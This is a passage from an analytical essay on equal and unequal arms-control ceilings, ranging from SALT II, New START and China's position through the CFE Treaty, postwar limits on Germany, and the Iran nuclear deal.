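With bombers included, the two totals were within 10 percent of each other, so an equal ceiling required fairly little of either side. To reach 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 launchers or bombers and the United States 33. More than 200 of the American bombers were already in storage.

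The final SALT II treaty restricted the freedom to mix by adding three equal limits under the overall ceiling: 1,320 for MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles, 1,200 for MIRVed missiles alone, and 820 for MIRVed ICBMs. The difference of 120 between the first two limits gave the Americans room for bombers with cruise missiles. Each of these bombers now counted once, however many missiles it carried, as long as the average was no more than 28 per bomber. The limit of 820 mattered mainly to the Soviet Union, which kept most of its warheads on land.

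The largest difference came from rules that also applied to both sides. Neither side could build more fixed ICBM launchers or convert launchers for light missiles to hold heavy ones. The Soviet Union already had 308 launchers for modern heavy missiles and the United States had none, so only the Soviet Union could have them. Another rule limited each heavy missile to ten warheads. The only American ICBMs with multiple warheads were 550 Minuteman IIIs, which carried three each.

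308 × 10 = 3,080 warheads

550 × 3 = 1,650 warheads

The Soviet heavy missiles thus took up 242 fewer places under the ceiling than the Minutemen and could carry nearly twice as many warheads.

The totals excluded the Backfire. American officials thought it could reach the United States with refueling or on a one-way flight, while the Soviets called it a medium-range bomber. Two days before the signing, Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the plane intercontinental range or increase its production rate, which he confirmed would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the treaty on the basis of these commitments. The restriction resembled a self-declared limit, because Brezhnev presented it as Soviet policy and did not have to admit that the Backfire was a strategic weapon.

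### Whether equal totals hid inequality

In the broadcast debate *The United States and SALT* (1979), an opponent said that the treaty "only appears to be equal" and failed to meet Jackson's standard. A supporter replied that the treaty set equal ceilings for the first time and ended a numerical imbalance in the Soviet Union's favor. Both described the treaty accurately, because the opponent was judging the forces and the supporter was judging the limits.

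Critics worried most about a surprise attack on American ICBMs. Aiming two warheads at each of the 1,054 American launchers would take 2,108 warheads, which 211 Soviet heavy missiles could deliver. The Soviet Union would still have 97 heavy missiles and the rest of its force. The American Minuteman IIIs had only 1,650 warheads, too few to aim two at each of the 1,398 Soviet launchers. On this one measure, the equal ceiling put the United States at a disadvantage.

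*SALT II*, a Heritage Foundation paper setting out the opposing arguments, summarized the Carter administration's position that the two forces were essentially equal, so marginal disparities among their components did not matter. The disparity in heavy missiles was more than marginal, but the administration had a good argument about the forces as a whole. The United States had spread its weapons fairly evenly among land missiles, submarines and bombers, according to American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996). An attack that destroyed every silo would have left thousands of warheads on submarines at sea. The Pentagon counted about 9,200 American strategic warheads and bombs at the start of 1979, and about 5,000 Soviet ones.

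Geography also complicated any comparison. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that the United States had to defend allies overseas, while the Soviet Union's allies were its neighbors. No single total could have satisfied both sides, because the Americans saw their overseas bases as a burden of their alliances and Moscow saw them as extra launchers.

The case for SALT II is stronger when the treaty is compared with having no treaty than when the two sides' forces are compared. Rejecting it would not have removed any Soviet heavy missiles, and the Soviet Union could have put more than ten warheads on each. The Senate never voted on the treaty, because Carter asked for a delay in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan attacked it in his 1980 campaign as too favorable to the Soviets, but as president he broadly kept to its limits until late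 1986.

### New START and its counting rule

Later treaties counted warheads as well as launchers, which addressed part of the critics' complaint. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. It also required the Soviet Union to halve its heavy missiles to 154.

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, went back to a simpler design. Each side could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not, and could choose its own mix within those limits. When the treaty took effect in February 2011, Russia declared 1,537 warheads on 521 deployed missiles and bombers, and the United States declared 1,800 warheads on 882. The limits on deployed forces therefore required cuts only from the United States, though Russia had to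 reduce its total launchers and bombers from 865 to 800.

Critics had predicted this. In testimony reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2023), one said that Russia was retiring old missiles and would soon be under the limit with or without the treaty. That is a fair account of the first few years, but the ceilings also limited what Russia could rebuild as it modernized its whole force.

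The same witness objected to the rule for bombers, which counted each one as a single warhead whatever it could carry. Sixty bombers able to carry 16 weapons each would count as 60 warheads, although they could deliver 960. A side could in theory deploy more warheads than before while reporting a reduction. The rule was crude, but it had practical reasons. Bombers on both sides normally stood without nuclear weapons on board, so an actual count would have been close to zero, and they are too slow to be much use in a surprise attack. The rule also avoided another argument like the one about Brezhnev's ten missiles on a plane. Although its wording was the same for both countries, it most benefited the one with more bomber weapons.

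### Expiry in February 2026

The treaty allowed one extension, which the two presidents used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, ending inspections, but said it would respect the numerical limits. Vladimir Putin then proposed that both countries keep to those limits for a year after the treaty ended. Donald Trump did not follow up on the proposal, according to Ahram Online's *China says it will not join nuclear talks 'at this stage'*, and New START expired on 5 February 2026.

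The two largest nuclear arsenals now had no agreed caps. The next day the Kremlin said that American and Russian negotiators had agreed that new talks needed to start quickly, while the United States emphasized that a future pact had to include China (Isachenkov and Keaten, *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests*, 2026). Almost eight months later the talks had not begun, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

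The equal ceilings themselves did not cause this breakdown. Russia offered to keep them, and the United States objected that they did not cover China, whose arsenal was growing.

### Why China refused the ceilings

The United States had already tried to bring China into the talks in 2019, when China had about 290 warheads and the United States about 6,185. Thomas Countryman, chairman of the Arms Control Association's board, told a House subcommittee that extending New START's limits to China would mean either "giving our blessing to a fivefold increase in China's weapon stockpile" or reducing American and Russian deployments to the Chinese level. The Arms Control Association's *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START* quotes his testimony and applies the treaty's counting rules to China's forces. China was thought to store its warheads separately from its missiles, so its missiles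 would have counted as zero warheads and its 20 nuclear-capable bombers as 20, under an equal ceiling of 1,550.

Chinese officials used the same arithmetic to present their refusal as an offer. In July 2020 Fu Cong, head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said China would be happy to join the next day if the United States would "come down to the Chinese level". He added that this was not going to happen (The Washington Times, 2020). CNN calculated in *China says it won't join nuclear talks* (2020) that the United States would have to eliminate more than 4,500 warheads to do so.

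An equal ceiling would have given China the same legal rank as the two superpowers without requiring it to dismantle anything, since its forces were far below the limit. Under the rule for acceptance, S would have been low or even negative. The difficulty was V, because a treaty like New START requires detailed declarations and inspections, and a small force depends more than a large one on an enemy's not knowing where everything is. In return, China would have received a limit that still left American forces several times larger than its own. It had also complained about American missile defenses, which New START did not limit. The United States was unlikely to offer the equal ceiling in the first place, because it had no wish to endorse a fivefold Chinese buildup.

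China's government objects to joining disarmament talks on grounds of fairness. On the day New START expired, its spokesman Lin Jian said that China's nuclear strength was "by no means at the same level" as that of the United States or Russia and that it would not join the talks for the time being. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on February 5, 2026* (2026) also records him calling the expiry regrettable and urging the United States to respond to Russia's proposal. China thus supported equal ceilings for the two countries with the largest arsenals. In October another spokesperson, Mao Ning, called Chinese participation at this stage unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik.

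The objection has weakened as China's arsenal has grown. In January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates reported by Vesti.az. The American lead over China had fallen from about 21 to 1 in 2019 to about 8 to 1. This gives China a reason to wait, since it will be in a stronger position when it accepts any later ceiling. A 2020 Carnegie Endowment essay argued that Beijing was confident it could outcompete Washington in the long run and had long suspected arms control of being a concession that the strong impose on the weak. The essay recommended that the United States offer to limit forces in which it is ahead, such as air- and sea-launched missiles, which would be an asymmetric offset.

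Counting launchers instead of warheads would make the gap between China and the other two powers look much smaller. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 launchers, and China has an estimated 550. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* proposes freezing all three countries' launcher numbers. A freeze would leave China with roughly 70 percent as many launchers as each of the others, close to the ratio Japan wanted in 1921, but about an eighth as many warheads as the United States. Limiting only launchers would also let the United States and Russia load more warheads onto their existing missiles, so the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) adds a pledge not to do that.

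Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits and gave no time frame, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But Xi's published remarks omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would cut 2,000 weapons if they stopped building, and that this was "a hard thing to do for me". If his account is right, China has moved from demanding equality to seeking a specific American cut in return for ending its buildup. After such a cut the United States would still have about 3,000 warheads, nearly five times as many as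 China.

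## Forces in Europe: equal ceilings, unequal cuts and Germany's own declaration

The American and Soviet totals under SALT II were close from the start, so an equal ceiling took little from either side. In Europe the Soviet Union held far more of the weapons under negotiation, and equal limits there required much larger cuts from it. If one party holds *a* weapons, the other holds *b*, and both must come down to a lower ceiling *C*, the difference between their cuts is

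(*a* − *C*) − (*b* − *C*) = *a* − *b*.

The larger party gives up its whole lead, however high or low the ceiling is.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, set a ceiling of zero on American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union had good reason to accept the larger cut, because American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet missiles could reach America's allies but hardly any of the United States.

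West Germany also owned 72 older Pershing missiles, for which the United States held the warheads. Soviet negotiators wanted them eliminated, but the Americans refused to bargain over an ally's weapons. In August 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl announced that he would dismantle the missiles once the superpowers had eliminated theirs. This removed the obstacle to the INF Treaty without putting a treaty limit on Germany. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

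### The equal ceilings of 1990

Twenty-two countries, sixteen from NATO and six from the Warsaw Pact, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Paris on 19 November 1990. The text (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 1993) divides them into two "groups of States Parties" and gives each group the same ceilings for five types of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. It also caps what any single country may hold. The table compares these limits with the holdings the Soviet Union declared at the signing and the maximum it then accepted.

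| Weapon | Ceiling for each group | Cap on any one state | Soviet holdings | Soviet maximum | Soviet cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 20,725 | 13,150 | 7,575 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 29,890 | 20,000 | 9,890 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 13,938 | 13,175 | 763 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 6,611 | 5,150 | 1,461 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,481 | 1,500 | None |

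The Soviet Union had to give up about 19,700 weapons in all, compared with about 2,400 for the United States, which kept only part of its army in Europe. Germany made NATO's largest cuts, mainly because it had just inherited the East German army's equipment.

According to Article VI, the cap on each state was meant to ensure that none had more than roughly a third of the weapons in the treaty area. Every party accepted the same cap, but only the Soviet Union was near it. The United States had about 5,900 tanks in Europe and could keep any number at home, because the treaty area excluded North America. The treaty area included the Soviet Union's most populous regions, but not its land east of the Urals.

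The treaty articles contain no unequal national quotas. Under Article VII, each group divided its ceilings among its own members, and each government then notified the others of its maximum. The six eastern countries settled their shares in Budapest, with 13,150 tanks for the Soviet Union, 1,730 for Poland, and smaller numbers for the rest. A country could later raise its maximum with 90 days' notice, but if its group had already allocated its full ceiling, another member had to lower its maximum.

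The Soviet cuts look much larger against figures from the start of the talks. In January 1989 the Warsaw Pact published its own count of 59,470 tanks for the Pact and 30,690 for NATO. By that count, a ceiling of 20,000 for each side would require the Pact to cut 39,470 tanks and NATO to cut 10,690. NATO had used narrower definitions and counted 51,500 Pact tanks and 16,424 of its own, so by its count it would have had nothing to cut.

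By the time of the signing, the Soviet Union had half as many tanks in the treaty area as in 1989. Its army had moved about 16,000 tanks east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply and nobody had to destroy them. After Western complaints, the Soviet government promised in June 1991 to destroy 6,000 tanks and 8,500 other weapons there.

The Soviet Union had also assigned some army equipment to coastal defense and naval infantry units, which it said the treaty did not cover. The other parties disagreed and held up ratification. The Soviet Union resolved the dispute with a statement, also dated June 1991, in which it accepted obligations "outside the framework of the Treaty" and promised to cut a further 933 tanks, 1,725 armored vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, as many as it had in those units. The other 21 governments replied with matching statements, and all 22 were legally binding.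 The Soviet government thus accepted the result the others wanted without conceding that it had misread the treaty.

### Why earlier talks failed and Moscow agreed

NATO and the Warsaw Pact had discussed equal force levels in Vienna since 1973, in talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions. NATO wanted both alliances to come down to the same number of troops in central Europe. The Pact at first proposed cuts of similar size on each side, which would have preserved its lead. In 1978 it accepted a common ceiling in principle but insisted that the two forces were already about equal. NATO thought the Pact had left more than 150,000 soldiers out of its count. The talks ended in February 1989 without an agreement.

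The dispute shows that equal ceilings keep inequality out of the treaty text but still require the party with more weapons to admit how many it has before anyone can work out the cuts. As long as the Soviet government denied that it was ahead, NATO could not get the larger Soviet cuts it wanted, even after both sides had accepted the formula.

Gorbachev removed this obstacle. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw or scrap 10,000 tanks in Europe without waiting for a treaty. The Pact then acknowledged, in figures from January 1989, that it had almost twice as many tanks as NATO. World Politics Review's *After Russia’s Exit, Time for West to Close the Book on CFE* observes that decades of negotiation succeeded only after Gorbachev came to power. He wanted to spend less on the military and had decided that the Soviet Union could defend itself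 with a smaller army.

For Moscow, the value of having no deal, N in the rule for acceptance, was also falling quickly. By the spring of 1990 the Soviet Union had agreed to withdraw its troops from Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and its alliance was falling apart. The treaty at least limited NATO, including a united Germany, in return for cuts to forces that Moscow was partly withdrawing anyway. It still required real sacrifices, because the Soviet Union had to destroy weapons on its own soil that no withdrawal agreement covered, while inspectors watched. Equal wording probably made this easier to defend in Moscow, but Soviet governments had rejected larger cuts under equally neutral wording for more than a decade.

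### When the equal groups disappeared

When the treaty entered into force in November 1992, neither the Warsaw Pact nor the Soviet Union existed. The parties had met in Oslo that June and kept the two groups as lists of countries, noting that the Pact's founding treaty was no longer in force and that some countries on the eastern list had never signed it. That list included eight former Soviet republics, which had divided the Soviet share among themselves in May. Russia's share was 6,400 tanks and Ukraine's was 4,080. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania stayed outside the treaty.

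The two groups still had equal ceilings, but the ceilings no longer balanced two alliances. NATO's sixteen countries could have 20,000 tanks, more than three times Russia's limit. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their combined allowance of 3,522 tanks still counted under the eastern ceiling, although those tanks now belonged to NATO members.

The reductions went ahead anyway. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty and the Adapted CFE* counts more than 52,000 weapons eliminated or converted between 1992 and 2008, nearly 18,000 of them beyond what the treaty required. It also counts about 6,000 inspections. Russia had about 5,500 tanks in the area by 1996, below its limit.

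Russia objected most to the limits on where it could keep its forces. The treaty divided central Europe into nested zones, with the lowest limits in the innermost one, and let armies move equipment outward. Article V set separate limits for the northern and southern flanks. Each group could have 4,700 tanks, 5,900 armored vehicles and 6,000 artillery pieces in active units across Norway, Iceland, Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, part of Turkey and four Soviet military districts. According to NTI, a security research organization, these limits were meant to make it harder for either side to encircle the other. They also prevented the Soviet army from moving the tanks it withdrew from Germany to the borders of Norway and Turkey.

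The breakup of the Soviet Union changed the effect of this rule. Russia kept two of the four districts, Leningrad and the North Caucasus, which made up about half of its territory in the treaty area. There it could have only 700 tanks in active units and 600 in storage. Ukraine was the only other country with a similar limit on where it could keep tanks at home, and Germany and France had none. The area along Russia's new southern border was now its least stable region, and in December 1994 Russia sent an army into Chechnya, which lay inside the flank zone. Russia was over the flank limits at the November 1995 deadline for reductions.

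Russia's complaint was therefore largely accurate. The same numbers applied to both groups, but Russia, the largest country on its side, had to leave half its territory lightly defended. Norway and Turkey also had a good argument, since the limits covered the forces closest to them and the Soviet government had agreed to those limits. In May 1996 the parties compromised by taking several Russian regions out of the flank zone and keeping the limits for the smaller area that remained. Russia gained considerable freedom to deploy its forces, while its neighbors could say that the original numbers still applied.

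### Adaptation and withdrawal

In November 1999, at a summit in Istanbul hosted by the OSCE, a regional security organization, the parties signed an agreement to adapt the treaty to a Europe without two blocs. The agreement replaced the group ceilings with a separate ceiling for each country and limits on the total forces, domestic and foreign, in each country's territory. The national ceilings were openly unequal, with 6,350 tanks for Russia and 1,812 for the United States in Europe, but each government had proposed its own and few complained. The agreement also let Russia keep more armored vehicles on its flanks.

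The adapted treaty never took effect. At Istanbul, Russia had also promised to withdraw troops from Georgia and Moldova, and NATO governments refused to ratify the treaty until Russia did so. Russia ratified it in 2004. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia held that it had done what was necessary and that the Western delay was unjustified. But Russian troops were still in both countries.

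The delay kept the original treaty, with its outdated groups and flank limits, in force. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia complained that NATO's new members Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had no limits, and it also wanted the limits on its own flanks removed. Russia's argument that enlargement could take NATO above its ceilings was weak, because the ceilings applied to fixed lists of countries rather than to the alliance, and the NATO countries held far fewer weapons than the treaty allowed. Russia had less to fear from the number of weapons than from allies, and possibly bases, moving closer to its borders.

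Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, which ended its detailed reports and the inspections on its territory. In 2015 it also stopped attending the treaty's consultative group, and in 2023, during its full-scale war in Ukraine, it withdrew. On 7 November its Foreign Ministry announced that the treaty had "finally become history for Russia" (The Moscow Times, 2023). In response, NATO members planned to suspend the treaty too, because they would not keep complying while Russia did not (Meduza, *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 2023). Germany's suspension took legal effect in April 2024 (German Federal Foreign Office, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)*, 2025).

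SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, blames the withdrawal on the failure to build a security system for the whole of Europe after the Cold War. That failure explains more than the flank limits do, because the parties had already eased those limits in 1996, more than a decade before Russia suspended the treaty. But the treaty was also fragile because it set equal limits for groups of countries, so it stayed equal only as long as countries stayed on the side where the negotiators had put them.

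### "Strategically exposed" Germany

Less than a decade after the Second World War, West Germany's neighbors wanted to restrict its weapons but also wanted its soldiers to help defend Western Europe. The West German government was reluctant to rearm as a second-class ally.

In May 1952 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty to create a European Defense Community with a common army. Article 107 prohibited all six from producing, importing or exporting war material without a license from the community's executive. The executive needed the unanimous agreement of the Council of member governments to license certain weapons, including atomic, biological and chemical ones, in "strategically exposed areas," which the article did not identify.

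Everyone involved knew that the "exposed strategic areas" were in Germany. The UK Cabinet memorandum *Germany* (1952), written two weeks before the signing, adds "i.e., Germany" in brackets after the phrase. A later British government paper held by the National Security Archive explains that the wording was vague because the treaty promised not to discriminate between members, so it could not openly prohibit production in one of them. The unanimity rule gave France and each of the other members a veto over German production.

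Chancellor Konrad Adenauer named West Germany in a separate letter, whose text he had settled with the American, British and French foreign ministers that February. The agreed text, in the Office of the Historian's *Paper Agreed Upon by Secretary of State Acheson, Foreign Secretary Eden*, describes West Germany as strategically exposed because of international tension. Adenauer's government would therefore "not consider it a case of discrimination" if the community placed no orders for these weapons with German factories, provided that German units received such weapons on the same terms as other units when their tasks required them. Germany could thus accept a limit on its industry without leaving its soldiers worse armed.

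The geographical reason was plausible, since an invading Soviet army would have reached West German factories first. But it was applied selectively, as no one proposed to close factories in the Netherlands or eastern France, which were not much farther from the front.

### Adenauer's declaration of 1954

The French National Assembly rejected the defense community in August 1954. Nine governments, including the United States, Britain and Canada, met in London a month later to find another way to rearm West Germany. They first tried to reuse the idea of exposed areas. According to the British paper, this failed because no other country would let anyone designate part of its territory as exposed. The other countries had accepted the general rule only while it was vague enough for them to assume that it did not apply to them.

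The governments' aims were hard to reconcile. All of them wanted to keep West Germany from making certain weapons, Adenauer wanted to avoid discrimination, and France insisted on its own freedom to make any weapon. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg were prepared to give up atomic, biological and chemical weapons themselves, so several countries might have renounced them together, but without France.

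Adenauer ended the deadlock by offering to renounce the manufacture of these weapons "quite voluntarily", and he said that the exposed areas were not the reason. The British paper describes his offer as an explicit acceptance of "de facto discrimination". Later that month a member of Parliament asked what representations to Adenauer had produced the declaration. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, replied "None", and called it "a voluntary act by the German Chancellor" (Hansard (1954)). Adenauer chose the moment and the words, but his allies had been asking for the same restriction since at least 1952, and the conference was unlikely to succeed without it.

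The agreements signed in Paris on 23 October 1954 turned the declaration into a treaty obligation. They brought West Germany and Italy into the Brussels Treaty, an existing defense pact that became the Western European Union. In the Foreign Office's *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955), the members "take note of and record their agreement with" Adenauer's declaration and attach it as an annex. He also promised that Germany would not build long-range or guided missiles, large warships or strategic bombers. The members could lift these additional limits by a two-thirds vote if Germany asked and NATO's supreme commander recommended it. The rules exempted short-range anti-aircraft missiles because of their range and purpose, and Adenauer had demanded the right to make them in 1952.

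Other parts of the protocols also avoided singling Germany out. One article set stock limits for members that had "not given up the right" to make atomic, biological and chemical weapons, as if each had made its own choice. All members accepted arms inspections on the European mainland. The protocols also set peacetime maximums for the forces each member would place under NATO command there. Two days before the signing, ministers were still arguing about how to express these maximums. Eden proposed one source of limits for Germany and another for the other countries, according to a record from the Office of the Historian. In the final text, the figures for West Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands all came from the same annex to the failed treaty of 1952. Germany's limits were twelve divisions and about 1,350 aircraft.

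The negotiators also rewrote the preamble of the Brussels Treaty, replacing a reference to steps to take if Germany renewed "a policy of aggression" with wording that promoted European unity. However, the naval article restricted only Germany to the ships it needed for defensive missions.

In the declaration, Adenauer promised not to make atomic weapons on German territory, but he did not rule out making them abroad or buying them. British officials thought that other rules mostly closed off these options, because Germany could not arm its forces with imported nuclear weapons without its allies' consent. Adenauer later recalled that the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had told him the pledge would hold only as long as circumstances did not fundamentally change. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* reports that American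 officials still wondered in the early 1960s whether Adenauer's successors would respect the pledge. Their doubts increased support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The members of the Western European Union gradually relaxed the limits on other weapons and had lifted all of them by the mid-1980s.

### The 370,000 limit of 1990

German unification raised the same problem. East and West Germany together had well over 500,000 soldiers in 1990, and the Soviet Union wanted a limit before it would give up its rights as an occupying power and withdraw its own troops. Kohl and Gorbachev agreed on 370,000 when they met in the Soviet Union in July.

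West Germany announced the number itself, and the settlement did not present it as a demand on Germany. On 30 August the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, told the CFE talks in Vienna, where more than twenty countries were discussing their forces, that his government would reduce the armed forces of a united Germany to 370,000 within three to four years. No more than 345,000 of these would be in the army and air force. Genscher called this a German contribution to arms reduction in Europe and said he assumed the other participants would make theirs in later talks. East Germany associated itself with the statement.

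Two weeks later the two German states and the four wartime allies signed the unification treaty in Moscow. Article 3, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (1991), quotes the whole Vienna statement, including the expectation that others would follow. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France "take note" of it. An apparent earlier draft, in the Swiss diplomatic archive Dodis, only summarizes the statement as a limit on Germany's total strength. The full quotation made the limit look more like Germany's own contribution to a European agreement and less like a condition of unification.

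Germany's promise was still a condition, because Article 4 linked it to the withdrawal of Soviet troops from East Germany by the end of 1994. Germany also confirmed the promise in a declaration attached to the CFE Treaty in November. In a separate declaration, all the parties promised only not to increase their peacetime troop strength while further talks continued. For a time, therefore, Germany was the only country committed to cutting its troops to a specific number. In July 1992 the others accepted national troop limits too, including 325,000 for France, 250,000 for American forces in Europe and 1,450,000 for Russian forces west of the Urals. Germany's figure, still 345,000 for ground and air forces, was listed alongside theirs.

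Both sides kept their promises. The last Russian troops left Germany at the end of August 1994, four months ahead of the deadline, and Germany had cut its forces to its limit by the end of that year. According to *Treaty on the Final Settlement with Respect to Germany* (2021), a history of the agreement posted online, the German armed forces had fewer than 250,000 active members by 2011.

### What the wording contributed

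Adenauer accepted much the same restrictions twice. They were described in 1952 as a consequence of Germany's exposed position, and in 1954 as its own free decision. If the wording had decided the matter for Germany, one version should have been much harder to accept, yet the West German parliament approved both sets of agreements. The new wording in 1954 mainly solved a problem for the other governments, which did not want a geographical rule that might apply to them.

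Germany's gains were probably more important. The occupation ended in May 1955, when West Germany became largely sovereign and joined NATO. It gave up nuclear weapons that it had no immediate prospect of building, and it gained American protection against the Soviet Union. France accepted German rearmament partly because Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the continent. Under the rule for acceptance, V was high for nearly everyone.

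The limits still hurt Germany's status. Adenauer spent years negotiating over letters, lists and formulas, and the agreed text of 1952 directly addressed the charge of discrimination. The wording gave him an answer to critics who said that Germany was accepting inferior rank, though it would have been a weak answer if Germany had not also gained sovereignty and an alliance.

In 1990 the material gains were larger still. Germany recovered full sovereignty and the right to choose its alliances, and about 340,000 Soviet soldiers were due to leave. The threat that had justified a large German army was disappearing, and defense spending was likely to fall anyway. Germany also remained in NATO, whereas it had no alliance when the victors of 1919 limited its army. Both the wording and the circumstances differed from those at Versailles, so the comparison cannot show how much the wording alone achieved.

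Germany's compliance is not a strong test of the wording either, because the 370,000 limit soon stopped constraining the size of its forces. Successive governments chose smaller forces to save money, and no chancellor has yet had to tell voters that the treaty prevented Germany from having the army it needed. Even the expansion planned in 2025, to about 260,000 active soldiers by 2035, would leave Germany more than 100,000 below the limit.

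## The Iran deal and the Montreal Protocol: unequal limits with an end date

Germany's 1990 troop limit has no end date, but Germany has not wanted a larger army. A government that expects to want more than a limit allows may insist on an end date. It can then tell its critics that it has accepted a temporary restriction rather than a permanently lower rank, as the Nixon administration could say of the five-year Interim Agreement.

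In the rule for acceptance, an end date lowers S, the restricted party's loss of status. It also shifts material value to that party, which gives up less, while the other parties are protected for a shorter time.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran placed special limits on the weaker party and let most of them expire. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out gases that damage the ozone layer, gave the weaker parties lighter duties at first and then brought them to nearly the same final limits as everyone else.

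### What Iran accepted, and for how long

Iran is a non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, but in 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building a plant at Natanz to enrich uranium. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors, or about 90 percent for bombs. In 2006 the UN Security Council told Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when Iran refused.

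On 14 July 2015 Iran, the European Union and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed on the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Iran would limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Most of the limits ran from 16 January 2016, when inspectors confirmed that Iran had carried out the first steps.

| Duration | Limit on Iran | End date |
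|---|---|---|
| About 8 years | Only small tests of advanced centrifuges, and no manufacture for later use | 2024, in steps |
| 10 years | At most 5,060 older centrifuges enriching uranium | January 2026 |
| 15 years | Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent, and only at Natanz | January 2031 |
| 15 years | A stockpile of no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium | January 2031 |
| 15 years | Daily access for inspectors at Natanz, and a 24-day limit on disputes over access elsewhere | January 2031 |
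| 20 years | Monitoring of key centrifuge parts | January 2036 |
| 25 years | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | January 2041 |
| Permanent | No work on nuclear explosives | None |

Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider rights of inspection, and to seek its ratification after eight years. Ratification would have made the wider inspections permanent, but it depended on a vote in Iran's parliament.

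The stockpile limit applied to uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, which is about 68 percent uranium by weight. The permitted stock therefore contained

300 kg × 0.68 × 0.0367 ≈ 7.5 kg of uranium-235.

The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the whole stock held less than a third of that. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges before the deal. American officials estimated that Iran needed two or three months to produce enough material for one bomb, and that the combined limits would lengthen this to about a year.

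That margin would have shrunk before 2031. From the end of the eighth year, Iran could make up to 200 centrifuges of each of two advanced types per year, at first without their rotors. At that rate, it could have had about 2,800 by the end of year 15. If each did the work of five old centrifuges, together they would have had nearly three times the capacity of the original 5,060.

### Recognition of a right or a delayed path to a bomb

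The text gave Iran's government plenty of language to use at home. It describes Iran's obligations as "voluntary measures" and bases several of them on Iran's own long-term plan, much as the agreements of 1954 recorded Adenauer's declaration. The preface states each side's expectations in a separate paragraph. Iran expected a "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" toward commercial enrichment, while the powers expected growing confidence that the program was peaceful.

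The powers also promised to treat Iran's program "in the same manner as that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state" in the NPT. In an interim agreement of November 2013, printed by The Jewish Press (2013), they had used almost the same words but promised this treatment only after Iran had carried out the final settlement "for its full duration". The 2015 sentence omits that phrase and ties equal treatment to successful implementation. In the interim agreement, the powers had also accepted that Iran would keep a "mutually defined enrichment programme", according to the text in the Arms Control Association's *Appendix C*.

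Iranian negotiators could present all this as recognition of a right to enrich. They had some basis, because the Security Council had demanded a complete halt and its permanent members now accepted a limited program. The legal claim was weaker, since the NPT's article on peaceful nuclear energy does not mention enrichment and American governments have denied that the article covers it. In a critical analysis, the Bipartisan Policy Center called the equal-treatment sentence a tacit admission that the powers were letting Iran enrich, and warned that countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which had refrained from enrichment, would now have reason to demand the same right. The powers had tried to prevent this by declaring in another paragraph that the deal set no precedent for other states.

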